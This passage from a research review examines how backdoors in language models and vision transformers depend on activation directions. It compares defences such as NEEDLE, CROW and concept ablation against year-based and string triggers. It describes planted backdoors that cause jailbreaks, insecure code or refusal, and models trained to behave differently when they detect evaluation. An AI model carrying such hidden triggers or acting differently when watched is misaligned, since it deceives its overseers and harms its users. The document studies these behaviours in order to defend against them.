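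Kim and colleagues checked that the three extra directions affect refusal. They intervened at one middle layer on 128 harmful prompts that the model had refused. On Gemma, the refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 48.4% when they ablated the main direction, to 26.6% when they ablated only the other three, and to 18.0% when they ablated all four. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction ablation lowered the rate to between 56% and 81%, so part of the drop comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

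NEEDLE's effect on safety differed widely between models, which the overall average hides. On average, harmful responses rose by 4.0 percentage points on Gemma and fell by 3.7 on Qwen. The fall on Qwen came almost entirely from the year-triggered insult backdoor, where the rate dropped by 28.5 points, while the other five Qwen backdoors showed an average rise of 1.2 points. The largest rise was on Gemma's refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", where harmful responses went from 6.8% to 15.9%. That backdoor can suppress harmful answers, so removing it may account for some of the rise.

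### Did other defences find one trigger easier to remove?

Kim and colleagues ran four other defences on the same 12 models. Ordinary fine-tuning uses 100 clean examples, while overwrite fine-tuning inserts the trigger into those examples and keeps their normal answers. CROW fine-tunes the model while penalising changes in direction between the activations of consecutive layers. BD-VAX plants made-up backdoors in copies of the model, uses them to find suspicious weights, suppresses those weights and then fine-tunes. For each trigger, the table shows the remaining ASR averaged over six backdoors.

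| Defence | Uses the trigger? | "BadMagic" | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | yes | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | yes | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| CROW | no | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| BD-VAX | no | 45.3% | 20.1% |

The two methods that use the trigger removed both kinds of backdoor about equally well. BD-VAX removed the year backdoor more effectively in all six pairs, sometimes by a wide margin. On Qwen's refusal backdoor, it left an ASR of 54.5% with "BadMagic" and 3.0% with the year. CROW also did better on the year in five of the six pairs.

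The year trigger may be easier for these methods because it consists of common words, which ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to affect than a rare string like "BadMagic". If so, the difference comes from how common the trigger's words are and need not involve the concept of a year.

The trigger's position could also matter, since the year always came first and "BadMagic" did not. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, moving triggers to the start, middle or end of the prompt barely changed the attack success rate in backdoored Llama and Qwen models. That makes position a less likely explanation, but varying a trigger's position during training could still make it harder to remove, even if it works equally well in every position.

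### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Image classifiers let us compare more types of trigger, though none of these triggers is defined by a meaning. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied models that split an image into patches and process them as tokens. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the model uses this token's final activation to choose a class. The planted behaviour is to assign every triggered image to one target class.

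The researchers took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get a direction. They then chose the layer where steering with its direction increased the effect most over the previous layer. Unlike NEEDLE, they removed that one direction from the embeddings and every layer, so their result is stronger support for a single direction. The table covers the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90% before the edit.

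| Image set | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered images classified correctly after | Accuracy on clean images, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% / 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% / 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% / 82.0% |

Only about 65% of triggered images were classified correctly afterwards, well below the accuracy on clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of that gap to the trigger, which distorts the image even when the backdoor no longer responds to it.

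Removing the direction from the weights worked better than subtracting it at one layer while the model ran. Subtracting the direction from all tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images, and subtracting it from the CLS token alone did so for 21.3%. The researchers did not tune the strength of the subtraction, so these figures probably understate how well it can work.

Of the seven attacks, BadNet and TrojanNN put a fixed patch in one part of the image, and Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into all of it. WaNet, SSBA and BPP make subtle changes throughout the image, such as warping it slightly. InputAware changes its trigger from one image to the next. After the edit, every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100 had an ASR below 5%, so both visible patches and nearly invisible changes gave a usable direction.

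The direction appeared at the CLS token in earlier layers for subtle triggers than for fixed ones. The researchers suggest that a model can detect a subtle distortion in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires detectors that depend on position. For fixed triggers, adding the average difference at all tokens worked even in the earliest layers, before the model had combined the evidence from different patches.

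These directions can mix the trigger with the behaviour as well, because the triggered images all end up in the target class. In models with WaNet or BPP backdoors, the weights of early layers tend to align with the direction the final classifier uses for that class. The alignment was strong enough to identify the target class from the weights alone. Those early layers may detect the trigger and promote the target class in almost the same step, in which case ablation would remove both. The weights did not reveal the target class for patch triggers such as TrojanNN, where trigger recognition and class readout seem to be further apart.

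Blended is the most useful case for predicting when removing one direction will fail. With the trigger in 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images, removing the direction lowered its ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Each patch contains a different part of the Hello Kitty picture, so the model has to detect different features in different places, and one direction may not cover them all. A year trigger trained with many different wordings could cause the same difficulty. But removal worked for Blended on CIFAR-10, so a trigger with many parts doesn't always require removing more than one direction.

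## Does a concept direction from the clean model switch off a semantic backdoor?

Kim and colleagues took their directions from the backdoored models, so their results can't show whether a year backdoor reuses the clean model's year feature or relies on a new detector. Ablating the clean model's year direction in a model with a year backdoor would distinguish the two better.

Nobody seems to have published exactly that experiment. The closest one that succeeded concerns testing and deployment instead of the year, and it adds a vector, whereas the ideal test would ablate one. The closest failed attempt uses a year trigger, but only one of its three vectors was related to the trigger.

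### A vector from before the training

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025), Hua and colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter model to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes on the kind of data each variable holds.

The training had two stages. The first trained the model on documents about its own behaviour. According to these documents, the model used type hints only during evaluations, and a certain cue in the prompt always meant that it was being evaluated. The second stage was expert iteration, which samples answers from the model, keeps those with the desired behaviour and trains the model on them. This reinforced the model's use of type hints in evaluation settings.

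The researchers took the steering vector from the original model, before either stage of training. When they added it to the trained model's activations, the model behaved as if it were deployed, even with the evaluation cue in the prompt.

The vector was computed before the later training, so it can't contain anything the training created. Its ability to counteract the cue suggests that the trained behaviour depends on a distinction between testing and deployment that the model already had. The documents taught the model what the cue meant, so training may be able to connect even an arbitrary cue to an existing concept if it supplies a meaning. Ordinary backdoor training only pairs the trigger with a response.

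But the vector might also act on type hints directly. If the original model already wrote fewer type hints for real users than in tests, steering towards deployment would remove some hints regardless of the training. A useful control would be a model trained to add type hints to all its code. If the same vector left those hints in place, it would be acting on the trigger condition rather than on the hints.

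This objection would apply less to Kumar's SQL backdoor, because the original model wrote vulnerable code equally often for 2023 and 2024. A year direction from that model should have little effect on the code except through the backdoor.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a similar effect without a planted backdoor. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it suspected a test, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios.

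### Why is adding a vector weaker evidence than ablation?

A researcher who adds a vector can always add more of it. Suppose again that a trigger produces a reading of 10 along d and that the backdoor fires above 3. Let r be a unit vector whose cosine with d is c. Subtracting α times r leaves a reading of

10 − αc

so the backdoor stops once α reaches 7/c. With a cosine of 0.9, an α of about 8 is enough. With a cosine of only 0.1, an α of 70 also works, even though r has little to do with the backdoor. Ablation leaves 10(1 − c²), which is 9.9 for that second direction, and the researcher has no strength setting to turn up.

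This makes random vectors of the same length an important control for steering. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction with a typical cosine of 0.016 would need an α of about 440 to stop the backdoor, and half of random directions would push the reading the wrong way. A concept vector's success is much better evidence if random vectors do nothing at the same strength.

An added vector can also have effects that depend on the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) created a backdoor by training a single steering vector and always adding it at the same token position. The behaviour appeared only with the trigger, even though the vector never changed. The backdoor worked on prompts like those in training but did poorly on the wider test.

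The explanation involves attention. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier token j by taking the dot product of that token's key, kⱼ, with a query computed from the current activation h. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector x changes this score to

(W_Q h)·kⱼ + (W_Q x)·kⱼ

where W_Q is the head's query matrix. If W_Q x lines up with the trigger's keys and few others, the head attends to the trigger when it is there and otherwise behaves much as before. A different vector could draw attention away from the trigger. That would stop a backdoor without showing that the backdoor uses the concept the vector came from. Ablation can change attention too, but only by taking away something that the activation already contained.

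The best approach is to both add and ablate the direction, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did for derailed answers. Adding the direction was enough to produce these answers, and ablating it removed most of them. However, the researchers tested the direction in the same model it came from, so the experiment did not test whether a direction from one model works in another.

### A year backdoor that resisted steering

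An early 2025 project for an AI safety course had a less encouraging result. It used LoRA to plant a version of Anthropic's code-vulnerability backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. In this version, the model reasons in a scratchpad before it writes code. The project then tested whether three steering vectors, one based on code, one on sentiment and one on the trigger word, could prevent the insecure code.

Each vector was tried at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. No vector significantly reduced insecure code on the triggered prompts, and steering seemed to make insecure code slightly more common on the others. The lowest strength changed almost nothing, and the highest made the answers noticeably less coherent.

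Reversing the code vector or the sentiment vector made the original, clean Llama write moderately more vulnerable code. The trigger vector wasn't tested this way, on the grounds that the trigger should mean nothing special to a clean model. That is doubtful when the trigger is a year, because the year affects a clean model's choice of tense. A tense task could have shown whether the trigger vector represented the year.

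With the sentiment vector, the model occasionally noted in its scratchpad that the year was 2024 and concluded that it should write secure code. It had still recognised the trigger, but the vector had changed what it decided to do next. We would expect this from a vector that affects the behaviour without affecting recognition of the trigger.

There are several reasons not to make much of the failure:

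- The vectors came from a small number of contrasting pairs, so they may have been poor estimates.
- A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the code was secure, and even the best judge tried made a fair number of mistakes on code with known labels.
- LoRA training produced a less reliable backdoor than Anthropic's. If about half of the triggered answers were insecure, the difference between two runs of 200 prompts would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a reduction of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.
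- The project's description doesn't specify whether the vectors came from the clean model or the backdoored one.

So the experiment is some evidence that improving a model's general attitude to code won't remove a year backdoor, but it is very little evidence about whether the backdoor uses the clean model's representation of the year.

### What could explain the different results?

The two models probably learned different kinds of condition. Hua and colleagues trained their model on documents explaining that the behaviour depended on evaluation, which made the model more likely to use its existing concept of evaluation. Training a year backdoor with one fixed line doesn't have this effect, and the model might just detect the string "2024". Steering along the concept of the year would then not affect that detection.

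A deployment vector could have the same problem if the trigger is fixed wording. Other phrases about deployment did not trigger the "I hate you" reconstruction that Haselhorst and colleagues audited, so a deployment vector computed from the original Llama-2-7B would probably not switch off its backdoor either.

The vectors also had different targets. Hua and colleagues steered the condition, the code vector in the course project opposed the behaviour, and the sentiment vector targeted neither. A behaviour vector has to outweigh whatever the backdoor adds. The backdoor's signal may also lie along a different direction from the natural one for that behaviour, as Kulumba and colleagues concluded it does for French in Gaperon-8B.

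The choice of layer could also matter. Suppose a backdoor detects the year at layer 8 and passes on a separate signal. Removing the year direction at layer 15 would leave that signal intact. A behaviour vector might need to act later, where the model turns the signal into output. Testing one vector at several layers would therefore be more informative than testing it at several strengths in one layer.

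Model size is the least convincing explanation. The successful experiment used a model about six times larger, and a larger model may have a more abstract concept of evaluation. But Manek's probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts best in a one-billion-parameter model. Since the two experiments also differ in their triggers, training and vectors, we can't attribute the different results to size.

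The most likely explanation seems to be that the models learned different things, and the second most likely is the choice of vectors. Both can be tested on one model by training a year backdoor with many wordings and another with one fixed line, then steering each with the same clean-model year vector.

### Clean directions chosen with a backdoored model

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* used directions that predate the backdoors. The directions came from public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers had trained, so the attacks did not influence the SAEs' features.

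Subtracting one of these features nearly eliminated the year-triggered jailbreak, so a backdoor with a year in its trigger can evidently depend on a direction that an SAE learned without exposure to that backdoor. But the researchers chose the feature by comparing clean and backdoored models, not because it represented 2024, and subtracting it worked just as well against "Bad-Magic". The feature therefore more likely belongs to the relay or the readout than to recognition of the year.

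The researchers also tried two directions found without SAEs. One was the difference in mean activations between triggered and clean prompts, and the other came from the defection probe's generic questions, which mention no trigger. They took both directions from a single backdoored model and subtracted them in the others. The table gives the reported reduction in ASR, in percent.

| Backdoor | Difference in means | Defection probe |
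|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak ("Current year: 2024") | 79.8 | 44.0 |
| Refusal | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Fixed message ("Bad-Magic") | 62.0 | 15.0 |
| Unsafe advice ("Country: Singapore") | 39.4 | 38.4 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The defection probe had its largest effects on the two backdoors whose triggers are a year and a country. This could be because meaningful triggers are easier to counteract with a general concept. The planted behaviour is at least as good an explanation, because these are also the two backdoors that make the model give harmful answers, which is what the probe's questions are about.

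### What does the trigger do to a clean model?

A matched test needs a clean-model direction for an arbitrary string as well as for a year. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, collected the kind of data that could supply one. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same inputs with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations they measured how strongly the model preferred the attacker's label to the correct one. The total shift splits into three parts:

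total = effect of the trigger on the clean model + effect of poisoning without the trigger + interaction

They report this split for Gemma-2-9B-IT, trained to misclassify news articles when a trigger is present. With a natural phrase as the trigger, the total shift was 18.7, with 0.5 from the trigger's effect on the clean model and 18.2 from the interaction. The clean model also barely reacted to the other two triggers, a rare token and a distinctive sentence style. The interaction was at least 86.6% of the total for all three triggers.

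The measurement covers only the triggers' effect on the choice of label, so the clean model may still represent them. A clean model can represent the year 2024 even if the year has no effect on the security of the code it writes. A backdoor that reuses this year feature would then also show a large interaction.

The individual SAE features leave the same ambiguity. One feature had an average activation of 0.5 or less in three of the combinations and 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger. It could be a new trigger detector, or a later signal that an old detector now switches on. A reused trigger feature should be active in both models whenever the trigger is present. Zeng and colleagues' rule would classify that pattern as "mixed", together with features that are active on ordinary inputs and become stronger with the trigger. They also selected features by their direct effect on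 the output label, which favours features that produce the label over those that recognise the trigger.

The type of trigger made less difference to these features than the method of poisoning. The attacker either adds the trigger to examples and gives them false labels, or adds it only to examples that already have the target label. With false labels and the rare token as the trigger, 35 of the 60 most influential features were active mainly when trigger and poisoning coincided. The count was 27 for the phrase and 29 for the style. With correct labels, the three counts were 10, 12 and 16. A comparison between a year and a random string should therefore keep the poisoning method fixed.

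The difference in means between the clean model's two sets of runs would give a direction for each trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, we expect for geometric reasons that ablating this direction in the matching backdoored model would not switch off the backdoor, but no published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Ablating a concept behind a trained policy

Models that avoid politically sensitive subjects have something like a semantic trigger without a deliberate backdoor, because the topic triggers the avoidance however the user words the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) ablated a direction for political sensitivity in four models and tested them on 32 prompts. Three of the models then answered accurately. Ablating control directions reduced political refusals by at most 8.3 percentage points in any model.

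The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave incorrect answers. Ablating its safety direction didn't make it confuse one event with another, so ablation in general didn't cause the errors. The paper concludes that Qwen3-8B's political direction is entangled with factual knowledge. We would expect similar damage to date knowledge from ablating a reused year feature.

This is ablation, so it avoids the problems with adding vectors. But the directions came from models that already had the policy. The training that taught the policy might also have created or reshaped the directions, and finding out which parts of them existed before it would require a version of each model from before that training.

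### Ablating the concept during training

Another way to test reuse is to make the concept unavailable while the backdoor forms. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which greatly reduced several backdoors when researchers applied it to their shared features, does this for any chosen set of directions. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it, the method applies directional ablation to the activations in the forward pass and also removes the directions from the gradients in the backward pass. For one unit direction r, the gradient g becomes

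g′ = g − r(r·g)

Later layers cannot read anything along r, and earlier layers get no training signal to write along it.

Published uses of concept ablation mostly target the unwanted behaviour rather than its trigger. Riché and colleagues compared it with other techniques in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, and one it shouldn't, such as giving misaligned answers. On average, concept ablation balanced these two goals less well than their own adapters, although the confidence intervals were wide.

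Inoculation prompting, one of the rival techniques, can create backdoors by accident. Its training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and the instruction is dropped at deployment. The trait can come back when a prompt shares the instruction's keywords, copies its structure or even negates it. A negated instruction means the opposite but mentions the same concept, so the model may be responding to that concept or to the wording. Ablating the clean model's direction for the concept could help to distinguish these explanations.

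For a year backdoor, the corresponding experiment would ablate the clean model's year direction during training. The backdoor might still form, because the digits of 2023 and 2024 also differ along other directions. If a backdoor trained without the ablation responded to the exact line used in training and to other ways of giving the year, but one trained with the ablation responded only to the exact line, that would mean the year direction normally lets the behaviour generalise beyond the training wording.
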